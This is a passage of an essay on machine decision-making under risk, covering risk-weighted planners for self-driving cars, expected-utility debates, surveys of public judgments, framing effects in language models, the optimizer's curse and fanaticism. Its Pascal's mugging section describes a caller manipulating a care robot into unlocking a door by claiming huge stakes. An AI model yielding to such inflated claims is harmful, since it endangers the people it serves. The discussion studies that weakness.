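Almost any attention to risk greatly reduced harm. Even the selfish planner, which ignored the risks to people outside the car, nearly halved the total harm and cut the harm to those people from 16.38 to 6.57. The Bayes principle, which minimises average risk across everyone, lowered that figure only a little further, to 5.58. It made a larger difference for pedestrians and cyclists, whose harm fell from 3.41 under the selfish planner to 1.58. More surprisingly, adding the other principles to the Bayes principle changed little. The combined planner reduced the harm to pedestrians and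 cyclists from 1.58 to 1.50 and raised the total from 14.90 to 15.21.

The equality principle protected pedestrians and cyclists best. Compared with the Bayes principle, it prevented 0.69 units of harm to them but added 5.42 units of harm to the car. A planner can make risks more equal by raising the lower one, which helps nobody. The maximin principle did worse than the selfish planner for every group, including the vulnerable people it might seem designed to help.

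Small differences in the table are weak evidence because there were few accidents and many scenarios were so hard that the best entries in a 2023 competition solved only 36% to 50% of them. The other road users followed fixed paths and never braked or swerved for the car, so Geisslinger could not meaningfully test the responsibility principle. This is a serious gap because that principle is probably the most controversial of the five. It would allow the planner to accept more danger for a pedestrian who steps into the road illegally, even though that pedestrian might be a confused care home resident.

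Changing only the weights can change which option the planner chooses. In options A and B, the average risk is 2% in A and 3% in B, and the average difference between two people's risks is 4 percentage points in A and zero in B. The maximin term is the same for both because someone could die in either, so the totals below leave it out. The planner picks the option with the lower weighted total. With equal weights, A's total is twice B's, so the planner would choose B. With the survey weights, the totals are 0.0154 for A and 0.0159 for B, so it would choose A. The choice switches from A to B when the weight on equality exceeds a quarter of the weight on average risk. An average of survey answers is a weak basis for a decision this sensitive, and Geisslinger acknowledges that his respondents were not representative and that an average is a compromise, not a consensus.

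When the journal article came out, the university's news service reported that the software had run only in simulations and would be tested on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

### Criticism and later work

Kirchmair and Paulo, a legal scholar and a philosopher, made an early criticism of the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). According to the summary in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they object that the planner takes some principles out of context, and that these can directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. Options A and B are a simple example. In Geisslinger's simulations, the principles largely agreed on which path to take, but in some scenarios the paths favoured by two of them were more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. The weights exist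 to resolve such conflicts, so conflict alone is not a strong objection. The objection about context is harder to answer. John Rawls, whose theory of justice inspired the maximin principle, was concerned with the basic institutions of a society, and his reasons for protecting its worst-off members do not obviously apply to a single manoeuvre in traffic.

Tolksdorf and his co-authors object instead that the planner estimates every risk from the car's point of view. When the car overtakes from another driver's blind spot, the planner may have exact information about the car's next move, but the other driver does not and might swerve into it. They are right that the planner does not model what other road users can see, but wrong to claim that it ignores differences in how badly a crash would hurt each side. Its harm formula gives the lighter vehicle a larger change of speed and treats pedestrians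 and cyclists separately.

Their own planner can minimise the car's risk, the risk to other road users as they would see it, or the sum of both. They tested it in 683 CommonRoad scenarios, giving the other road users low, moderate or high uncertainty about the car's movements. At one junction, the version that minimised only the car's risk turned left in front of an approaching vehicle, while the other two waited for it to pass. Compared with minimising only the car's risk, minimising the sum raised that risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk of each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only other road users' risk produced the highest total risk, because it put the car in much more danger and did not reliably make others safer.

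Minimising the sum is close to applying the Bayes principle with a better estimate of what other people know. These results therefore add to the evidence that a car can lower the danger to others by counting their risks, while giving up little itself, but they are not evidence about equality or the worst-off. Tolksdorf and colleagues also measured success by the risk scores that their planner minimised, not by accidents. They set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and those drivers never reacted to the car.

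Total harm can be low even when it is unfairly distributed. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, warns that a system designed to reduce the number of crashes could shift danger from people in cars to people outside them. Such a shift might go unnoticed if only total harm is measured. In Geisslinger's results, total harm was only 2% higher under the selfish planner than under the combined one, but pedestrians and cyclists suffered more than twice as much. To detect this, a regulator would need separate figures for each group, because Geisslinger found that the planners' paths looked almost the same in any single scenario.

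Hölzer recommends that a car facing a crash should brake by default rather than swerve. This would stop the car from choosing a new victim at the last moment, and it is far easier to program and inspect than a weighted sum of principles. But a car distributes risk even when no crash is imminent. If it drives between a lorry and a cyclist, giving the cyclist more room increases the danger to its passengers, and the braking rule does not specify how much room to leave on each side.

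## Whether the act with the best expected outcome is the right act

A self-driving car can follow the path with the lowest expected harm and still hit a cyclist whom it would have missed on another path. Whether the car acted wrongly depends on whether the right act is the one that turns out best or the one that is best given the evidence at the time. A machine that maximises expected utility can only aim for the second.

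### Three drugs and ten miners

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a case in which the act with the best expected outcome is certain to differ from the act with the best actual outcome. A doctor has three drugs for a patient with a skin complaint. Drug A is sure to bring partial relief. One of drugs B and C would cure the patient completely and the other would kill him, and the doctor cannot tell which is which.

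| | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Give B | 100 | −1000 | −450 |
| Give C | −1000 | 100 | −450 |

Almost everyone agrees that the doctor should give A. Yet she knows that A is not the best drug available, because whichever drug is the cure would score 100. If the right act is always the one that will turn out best, she knowingly does the wrong thing by giving A.

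A machine that maximised its chance of doing what is in fact best would never give A. It would give B or C and kill half its patients. An engineer could build such a machine by accident, by having experts label thousands of past cases with the drug that would have worked best and training a program to predict those labels. No case would be labelled "A", so the program would never recommend it.

Donald Regan, an American legal scholar and philosopher, had published a similar case in 1980, which Derek Parfit later made famous. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and floodwater is rising. The rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in, and they have enough sandbags to block only one. All ten miners will live if the rescuers block the right shaft and drown if they block the wrong one. If they block neither, the water divides between the shafts and drowns only the miner who is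 lowest down. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine. The rescuers should block a shaft only if they are more than 90% sure that the miners are in it.

### The objectivist reply

Objectivists think that people ought to do what is in fact best. They answer both cases by distinguishing what people ought to do from what it is reasonable to do when they don't know what that is. The doctor ought to give the cure, but she cannot identify it, so giving A is reasonable and nobody should blame her for it. The philosopher Peter Graham adds that a conscientious person cares about how serious a wrong is, and so would commit a minor wrong for certain to avoid a 50% chance of killing someone.

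The way people give advice supports objectivism. Suppose that as the doctor reaches for A, a pharmacist who knows that B is the cure tells her that she ought to give B. The pharmacist seems to be correcting the doctor's answer to the question of what she ought to do. But if what she ought to do depends on her evidence, her answer was already correct. Opponents reply that the doctor wants to act on the best evidence she can get, and that the pharmacist's advice adds to that evidence and raises the expected utility of B to 100.

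The dispute matters less for a machine than for moral theory, because both sides would have it give A. An objectivist still needs a way to compare a certain minor wrong with a possible grave one, and expected utility is an obvious candidate. The difference between the best act in fact and the best act on the evidence also determines the value of further evidence. A test certain to identify the cure would raise the doctor's result from 80 to 100, so it would be worth up to 20. An imperfect test helps only if it can make her more than 98.2% sure which drug is the cure, because switching from A gains 20 if she is right and loses 1,080 if she is wrong. If the test left her only 95% sure, she should still give A, so it would be useless.

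The act that is best given the evidence can also differ from the act that is best given the agent's beliefs. *Ethical Choice under Uncertainty*, an online forum post, defines an ethical agent as one that maximises expected value under its own beliefs. By this definition, someone who rescues a drowning child acts well even if the child grows up to be Hitler, and someone who does harm because of an honest but foolish belief is stupid, not unethical. The definition suits people better than machines. The care robot with a prior of 0.1% was right to wait given that prior, but its designer might have learned from medical records that the prior was far too low. The post adds that an agent can always seek more information, so ignorance is not a complete excuse. However, a robot that is confident in a false belief will usually expect to gain little by checking it.

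### Criterion and procedure

A criterion of rightness specifies what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is a method for choosing an act. Cloos uses this distinction to defend his home robot against the charge that utilitarianism requires omniscience because it requires knowing in advance which act will turn out best. He replies that most utilitarians treat utility as a criterion and don't require anyone to establish that an act meets it before acting. The robot can therefore use a separate decision procedure, and Cloos designs it to maximise expected utility.

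This answers the charge but creates another problem. If the criterion is the actual outcome, a robot that gives drug A follows its procedure perfectly but is certain to act wrongly. Cloos writes that decision theory can "calculate the right action", but under that criterion it can't do so in the drug case. He could avoid the problem by making expected utility the criterion as well. Giving A would then be right even though another drug would have worked better.

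Cloos gives the same reply to critics who say that no machine could calculate all the consequences of every act for everyone affected. The reply is less convincing here, because maximising expected utility can also take too much calculation. A robot may need a simpler procedure, such as a table of action thresholds that its designer worked out in advance. The designer can use expected utility to judge the whole table instead of each act.

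Separating the criterion from the procedure also doesn't explain why an average over possible outcomes should guide the choice when only one of them will happen. Defenders of expected utility mainly argue from the axioms of rational preference and from the results of many repeated choices.

### Testing the axioms

The argument from axioms relies on representation theorems proved by Savage and by von Neumann and Morgenstern. Anyone who rejects the theorems' conclusion must reject at least one axiom. Von Neumann and Morgenstern use four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), and some are easier to defend than others.

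Completeness is the easiest axiom to doubt. A patient may be unable to say whether a risk of blindness is worse than a risk of paralysis. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a small bonus to one option, such as leaving hospital a day earlier, would make her prefer it, but often it doesn't. A machine still has to choose for her, though its choice need not mean that one risk is better. Without completeness, a designer can use several sets of utilities and have the machine reject any act that is worse than the same alternative on all of them. The method can then still rule out some acts, but it may not identify a single best one.

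Transitivity is harder to give up. Suppose a robot can book one of three ambulance services, which take 8, 9 and 10 minutes and cost €300, €200 and €100. If two services differ by a minute or less, it prefers the cheaper one, and otherwise it prefers the faster one. It therefore prefers 9 minutes to 8, 10 to 9, and 8 to 10. If each switch cost a small fee, the robot could pay three fees and end up with the booking it started with. Critics of this argument point out that a robot with foresight would refuse to start switching. Even so, the robot can't use this rule to choose among all three services, because for each one it prefers another.

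People who say that no risk of death is worth a trivial gain reject the continuity axiom, but few of them live that way. For example, most will cross a busy road to buy cheaper bread. The axiom is harder to defend when the stakes are extreme and the probabilities are very small.

Someone who accepts all four axioms need not maximise the average of numbers that a designer has written down. Sen's objection to Harsanyi also applies to the care robot. If the designer chose −100 and −20 by estimating the resident's welfare, the theorem does not require the robot to maximise their average.

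### Allais's choices and Buchak's theory

The French economist Maurice Allais raised the best-known objection to the independence axiom in 1953. In a simplified version, a person draws one of 100 numbered tickets and chooses first between A and B, then between C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1 million | €1 million | €1 million |
| B | Nothing | €5 million | €1 million |
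| C | €1 million | €1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | €5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A, because it guarantees them a million, and then D, because its chance of winning is almost as good as C's and its prize is much larger. No set of utilities fits both choices. The last column is the same for A and B, and for C and D, so only the first two columns should matter. In those columns A is identical to C and B to D, so anyone who chooses A should also choose C. The same conflict can arise in a rescue if we replace the prizes with 100 and 500 lives saved.

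Savage himself made the two popular choices when he first saw the problem, but after laying out the tickets in this way, he decided that one of them had been a mistake. Others defend the choices by describing the outcomes more fully. They argue that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than winning nothing after a long shot. Similarly, if a rescuer passes up a certain rescue for a gamble and people die as a result, their families would have a complaint. This reply resembles Broome's answer to Diamond's kidney lottery, and it needs the same safeguard, a weight fixed in advance.

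Lara Buchak, an American philosopher, instead thinks that the popular choices can be rational as they stand. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she lets an agent give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one, the risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = U(worse) + r(p) × [U(better) − U(worse)]

The function r describes the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, and a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%. With more than two outcomes, the agent starts with the utility of the worst one and adds the gain from each outcome to the next better one, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

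If €0, €1 million and €5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the cautious agent values A at 1, B at 0.9901, C at 0.0121 and D at 0.02. It therefore chooses A over B and D over C. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose B and D. If the care robot used the same r, its threshold for acting on a possible stroke would fall from 2.4% to about 1.2%, even though the probabilities and utilities were unchanged.

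Buchak's agent can have trouble following its own plans. Suppose it plans to take the certain million in the choice between A and B, but then learns that its ticket is between 1 and 11. It must now choose between a certain million and a 10-in-11 chance of €5 million, which it values at about 1.65, so it abandons the plan and gambles. Beforehand, it would have paid a small fee not to receive the news. Buchak accepts that, on her theory, turning down free evidence is sometimes rational. That is a serious drawback for a robot that revises its plans whenever its sensors send new readings. A designer could make the robot keep to its original plan, but it would then sometimes perform an act it no longer rates as best.

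The theory also raises the question of whose attitude to risk a machine should adopt. Buchak has argued that someone choosing for a person whose attitude is unknown should be as cautious as is reasonable. This makes sense for the care robot and its one resident, but a car that is cautious on behalf of its passengers may put cyclists in more danger.

Some kinds of caution are compatible with maximising expected utility. For example, a designer can give extra weight to major disasters by treating 100 deaths as more than 100 times as bad as one death. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024) reports an objection by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that utilitarian calculations with expected utility rule out this extra weight, although many people would want it. The objection applies if utility is proportional to the number of deaths.

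### Whether the long-run argument covers a single choice

The other argument for maximizing expected utility is that it produces the best results in the long run. Suppose one act is certain to save one person, and another has a 2% chance of saving 100. The gamble saves two people on average. Over 1,000 such independent decisions, someone who always gambles has about a 99% chance of saving more people than someone who always takes the certain rescue. But the gambler has an 82% chance of saving nobody in ten decisions, and a 98% chance of saving nobody in a single decision.

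The argument therefore depends on having many, largely independent choices. A manufacturer with 10,000 care robots has many choices, even if each resident has only one stroke, but their independence is doubtful because every robot runs the same software. If the prior is wrong, it is wrong in every home, and the errors add up instead of cancelling out.

The long-run argument also requires that no single bad result end the series. Suppose a gamble doubles a hospital's emergency fund 60% of the time and wipes it out the other 40%. Each round multiplies the expected fund by 1.2, so a manager who maximised its expected size would keep playing. After ten rounds the expected fund would be about six times the original, but the chance of having any money left would be only 0.6%. A manager can avoid this by choosing utilities that reflect what the hospital could no longer do if it lost the money, but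 those utilities cannot be derived from the long-run argument.

It also gives little support to the choice in the mine, which the rescuers will face once. A better argument for blocking neither shaft is based on each miner's own chances. If nobody knows which miner is lowest, each has a 90% chance of surviving if the rescuers block neither shaft and a 50% chance if they block one. All ten should want the rescuers to block neither, even if the choice is never repeated. But a miner who knows he is the lowest has a 50% chance if they block a shaft and none if they don't. Blocking neither still has the higher expected utility, since it saves nine, but the rescuers can no longer justify it to him by pointing to his own chances.

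### How people judge a machine that takes risks

Krügel describes patents by Google and Waymo in which a car estimates the risk of several manoeuvres, including the risk to other road users, and selects the one with the highest expected utility. Since some developers have already considered this rule, it is useful to know whether the public would accept a car that follows it, although the patents do not show that any car on the road does.

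*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two online experiments with 1,638 participants. In the first, a pedestrian suddenly appeared in front of a self-driving car. The car could brake in its lane and risk hitting the pedestrian, or swerve while braking and risk hitting a bystander on the pavement. The probability of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%, and that of hitting the bystander was either 50% or unknown.

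When both probabilities were known, people took them into account. *To crash or swerve?*, a 2018 press release from the Society for Risk Analysis, reports that nobody chose to swerve when the pedestrian's risk was 20% and the bystander's was 50%. When both risks were 50%, participants found staying more acceptable, which is compatible with minimising expected harm because the two options tie. A summary by Mobility Lab, a transport research organisation, reports that 66% wanted the self-driving car to swerve when staying was riskier. The other third apparently preferred to stay even though swerving would have lowered the chance of a collision from 80% to 50%. The press release also reports that more than 85% preferred staying, but that cannot have been true at every level of risk.

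When the bystander's risk was unknown, the pedestrian's risk affected preferences less, and about 70% preferred staying in the lane. Meder and colleagues conclude that people regard braking in the lane as a reasonable default, even when it does not minimise expected loss. Following this default doesn't require estimating the outcomes of the alternatives, so it could be a good rule for a car with poor information. It is harder to defend for a car with reliable estimates, unless endangering a bystander is wrong for reasons other than the expected harm.

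In the second experiment, 766 people judged the car after learning what had happened. If it had stayed in its lane, the outcome did not affect their view of what it should have done. If it had swerved, about 40% preferred swerving when it had hit no one, but fewer than 20% did when it had hit someone. The car had the same evidence in both cases, so these participants partly judged the swerve by its result. A manufacturer whose cars swerve to minimise expected harm can therefore expect more blame after an unlucky swerve than after an equally unlucky emergency stop.

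In *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) varied the number of possible victims as well as the probabilities. Each of the 1,011 American participants in their three studies judged one dilemma. In the first two studies, a runaway trolley was heading for five people, and diverting it would certainly kill one person.

| Chance that the trolley would kill the five | Expected deaths without diverting it | Participants who would divert it |
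|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 92% |
| 99% | 4.95 | 91% |
| 20% | 1 | 49% |

We would expect the even split in the last row if people counted expected deaths, since one person dies on average either way. At intermediate probabilities, support for diverting the trolley fell gradually. If everyone had minimised expected deaths, support would have stayed near 100% until the two options tied. Some participants probably gave more weight to the chance that nobody would die, but we can't tell from these studies how any one person's judgement changes with the odds, because each person saw only one dilemma.

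In the third study, a self-driving car had to endanger either five road workers or one. The chance of an accident was 1% for the single worker and between 0.2% and 1% for the five. The answers were almost the same as in the trolley cases, and 90% of participants chose to endanger the single worker when both risks were 1%. People therefore seem to judge small everyday risks much as they judge certain deaths.

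In a later German study with 1,807 participants, which Krügel's thesis also describes, people chose a self-driving car's sideways position between two other road users. The middle position had the lowest overall chance of a collision, and a follow-up confirmed that participants understood this. On average, they still placed the car closer to the vehicle with fewer passengers, which lowered the risk of a crash with many victims, even when they were asked to imagine themselves inside the self-driving car. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, found a similar departure from minimising the chance of an accident among almost 11,000 participants in eight countries.

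These results count against a car that only tries to avoid collisions, whatever their severity. They support maximising expected utility less strongly, because many other rules also depend on both probability and severity. People may also weigh some victims more heavily than others. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, participants more often wanted the car to save pedestrians as the pedestrians' risk grew, and that risk did not generally have to be as high as the driver's. A designer can learn from surveys like these which choices people will accept, but the surveys don't record the reasons that would show whether a choice is right.

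### How language models choose between gambles

A language model that recommends a gamble may be responding to the wording instead of the odds. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. People tend to choose the certain option when they read that 200 people will be saved, and the gamble when they read that 400 will die. The outcomes and probabilities are the same in both versions, so no attitude to risk can justify this reversal. Both expected utility theory and Buchak's theory rule it out.

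In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models this problem and three others about money, equipment and land. When given no further information, all six chose the safe option much less often under the loss wording than under the gain wording. The gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option every time under the gain wording and 38% of the time under the loss wording.

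When the models could also read up to four information cards about the options, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. The cards mostly gave reasons to prefer the safe option, so they may have narrowed some gaps without making the models less sensitive to wording. The results also combine all four topics, only one of which involves human lives.

All six are older models, and they had to answer without reasoning first. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge and co-authors (2026) in which the wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) tested five models on scenarios with identical probabilities and suggests that models may pick up such tendencies from the human language they learn from.

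Advice on serious personal decisions can change in the same way. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights. They described the same odds in two ways, for example as a 60% chance of success and as a 40% chance of not succeeding. They then asked seven models to recommend for or against acting, or to answer "uncertain". The recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases. The rate was 63% for GPT-4o-mini, 33% for GPT-5 and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

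Only 0.63% of cases switched directly between yes and no. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. That can still matter to a patient, who might seek a second opinion after "uncertain" but give up on a treatment after "no". In a further test, putting the probabilities into a standard form reduced the rate of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%.

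Other researchers test whether models' preferences are consistent enough for expected utility to describe them. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms as its standard, and *Utility Engineering* (2025) checks whether the value a model gives a lottery matches the average value of its outcomes. The axioms assume that two descriptions of the same lottery are interchangeable, so a model could satisfy all four under each wording separately and still give opposite advice about the same treatment when the wording changes.

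A designer can have ordinary software make the final choice from stated probabilities and utilities, since the formula gives drug A a value of 80 regardless of the wording. But if a language model supplies those numbers, the wording can still affect them. Zhang and colleagues found that models rated the same action about 0.3 points riskier on a five-point scale under the loss wording. The designer should therefore ask the model for each estimate under both wordings and investigate any that disagree.

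## Extreme stakes and unreliable estimates

Software can multiply probabilities by utilities correctly even when the estimates are poor. Choosing the option with the highest total then adds another error, since an option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose a hospital's software compares three treatments that each have a true value of 0. It estimates each value with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1, so no single estimate is biased. But the software recommends the treatment with the highest estimate, and the highest of three such estimates averages 0.85, even though the treatment's true value is 0. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) uses this example to introduce the effect it is named after, which is that the option with the highest estimate is usually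 worse than its estimate.

The disappointment grows with the number of options. With 30 options, it is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig quoted in the online article *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. It shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. If they are one standard deviation apart, the software picks the best of three treatments 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. If they are two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. The original paper gave disappointments of only 0.22 and 0.05 for these cases because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

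*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who studied the same bias independently, points out that the hospital can make the right decision and still be disappointed, because the forecast was too optimistic. If the estimates for all the treatments are equally uncertain, the treatment with the highest estimate is still the best choice. But an overly optimistic forecast does damage when someone compares it with a fixed standard. A self-driving car that picks the least risky of hundreds of paths will tend to underestimate that path's risk, so it may exceed a maximum acceptable risk without detecting it. This bias is smaller if the risk estimates for all the paths rely on the same predictions, since their errors then rise and fall together.

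### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and apply Bayes's rule to it. The software starts with a prior for how good such treatments tend to be. Suppose their true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 (the variance is the square of the standard deviation), and that both the true values and the errors follow normal distributions. Then

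corrected value = estimate × prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

| | Estimate | Error variance | Fraction kept | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 5 | 4 | 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2 | 1 |
| Treatment B | 2 | 0.25 | 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 | 1.6 |

The hospital should choose B, even though A's estimate is more than twice as high. A's estimate might have come from a small trial and B's from a large one, so most of A's apparent advantage is probably luck. A still has about a 27% chance of being better.

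If the prior and the error variances are right, the treatment the hospital chooses will on average be worth exactly its corrected value. But the prior and the error variances are difficult to get right. If the true values had a variance above 2.25 instead of 1, A would rank first again. A would also rank first if the variance were 1 but the average true value were above 1, because the correction moves estimates towards the average and moves A's the most.

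The hospital can learn the prior from its records. If hundreds of past estimates had an error variance of 4 and a total variance of 5, the variance of the true values must have been about 1. The error variance is harder to check when a language model supplies both the estimate and its margin of error. An overconfident model gives margins that are too narrow, so the software corrects its estimates too little.

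The normal distribution is also an assumption. With a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a true value above 5 has a probability of about one in 3.5 million. If a few treatments are that much better than the rest, the formula will shrink their estimates too far and the hospital will miss them. The formula also can't detect a systematic bias, such as a manufacturer that exaggerates the results of every trial.

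### Pascal's mugging

Very large stakes can outweigh even a tiny probability. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10¹⁵ lives has an expected value of 1,000 lives. A machine that maximised the expected number of lives saved would therefore take that chance instead of rescuing 900 people for certain, even though it would almost certainly save nobody. If a billion machines each took such a gamble independently, the chance that any of them succeeded would be only about 0.1%.

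Other people could exploit such a machine. In 2007 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name "Pascal's mugging" for a case that the philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned into a dialogue. In the dialogue, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the mugger keeps raising the reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet. A stranger could similarly phone the care robot and say that 10¹⁵ people will die unless it unlocks the front door. If the robot assigns this a probability of one in a trillion, the expected number of deaths from leaving the door locked is 1,000.

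An obvious defence is to give bigger claims lower probabilities. The caller can easily add zeros to the number of victims, but gains nothing by doing so if the robot's probability falls at least tenfold whenever the number grows tenfold. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that such a penalty is justified because very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of so many others. Yudkowsky objected that someone who applied the penalty consistently would have to reject any theory on which we can affect vast numbers of people, even given evidence that would otherwise be overwhelming.

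Correcting for unreliable estimates has a similar effect. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that we should not take the expected value of a poorly supported claim literally. If a claim of size x has a typical error as large as x, the formula above reduces it to x / (1 + x²). A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so the larger claim counts for less.

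These defences work because the evidence is bad, so they do not apply to small probabilities backed by good evidence. An asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide strikes the Earth about once every 150 million years. Going by that rate alone, the chance of an impact in the next century is about one in 1.5 million, and if it killed all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be over 5,000. Few people think it foolish for a government to spend some money on preventing such an impact.

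### Capping utility or ignoring small probabilities

Putting an upper bound on utility can limit the influence of very unlikely outcomes with enormous stakes. Suppose the utility of N good lives is N / (N + 1 billion), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Saving one life for certain is then worth about a billionth. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving any number of lives is worth at most a trillionth, so the certain rescue always has higher expected utility.

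The cap has the strange side effect of making the right choice depend on how things are going in places that neither act can affect. Suppose one act would certainly save a billion people and another has a 50% chance of saving four billion. If N counts only these people, the safe act has an expected utility of 0.5 and the gamble 0.4. But if a trillion good lives already exist in other galaxies and N includes them, further lives add utility at a nearly constant rate, so the gamble is worth almost twice as much as the safe act. A designer could avoid this by counting only the lives that the machine itself affects, but many machines that each did this could together save fewer people than if they kept a common count.

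*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) adds an example with a coin toss. In the first gamble, heads gives someone 10¹⁰ years of happy life and tails an hour of misery. In the second, heads gives 10⁸⁰ years and tails an hour and one second of misery. If the value of 10¹⁰ happy years is already very close to the cap, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years, and the first gamble counts as better. Each outcome has a probability of one half, so the cap also distorts choices that don't involve tiny probabilities.

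Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), recommends treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero, whatever the utilities. He argues partly that a person is unlikely to see an extreme long shot succeed in one lifetime, but a fleet of machines makes far more choices than one person. Suppose each care robot ignores probabilities below one in a million, and the daily risk of a certain kind of fire in each home is one in two million. Across 10,000 homes there would be almost two such fires a year on average, and no robot would have done anything to prevent them. Over a year, the risk in each home is about one in 5,500, which the robots would act on, so whether they ignore the danger depends on the period over which the designer has them calculate it.

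Dividing outcomes more finely causes the same difficulty, since any outcome falls below the threshold if the designer describes it in enough detail. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. Under the repaired rule, saving one life with a probability just above the threshold would still beat saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule either again favours extreme long shots or produces circular preferences.

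### The devil's deals

Beckstead and Thomas think every theory has to accept something unattractive here. They imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

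There are three ways to respond, each with a cost:

- A *timid* theory rejects one of the swaps. At some point, no increase in the reward can make up for a tiny drop in its probability.
- A *reckless* theory accepts all of them, and so gives up any certain good for a minute chance of a large enough one.
- A *non-transitive* theory holds that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

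Expected utility theory leads to timidity if utility has an upper bound and to recklessness if it does not. Buchak's theory of risk aversion does not help on its own. The cautious attitude used earlier squares the probability of a gain, so a one-in-a-trillion chance gets a weight of 10⁻²⁴. A mugger could get the same result by promising 10²⁷ lives instead of 10¹⁵, which is no harder to do.

Timidity is hard to defend even when the probabilities are moderate. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 10% chance of triggering a mechanism that saves 1,000 people. An engineer can redesign the mechanism to save 10,000, but with a 1% chance that it fails and saves only 999. This looks like a great improvement. The next redesign has the same failure rate, and saves 100,000 if it works and 998 if it fails. After 1,000 such changes, the mechanism saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people if it works and nobody if it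 fails. If every change was an improvement, a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number is better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000. A timid theory implies that this is false for some such numbers, so it also implies that at least one of the changes was not an improvement.

Reckless theories have a problem with infinite gambles. The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Its expected utility is infinite, so it is better than any prize it could pay. Suppose someone holds tickets for two such gambles and plays one. Whatever it pays, they will want to swap the prize for another play, even though they knew beforehand that the two tickets were equally good. Beckstead and Thomas prove that a similar problem affects every reckless theory, including those that don't use expected utility.

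### Following the expectation anyway

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defends choosing a tiny chance of enormous value over a certain but modest benefit. Wilkinson calls this view "fanaticism", which is roughly what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. His main example is a choice between giving $2,000 to a malaria charity, which will certainly save one life, and giving it to speculative physics research, which has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

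Wilkinson answers those who find this absurd by pointing out that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study he cites, many people rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. In another, participants would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people treat a 1% chance as zero, their reaction to a one-in-a-trillion chance is not very reliable.

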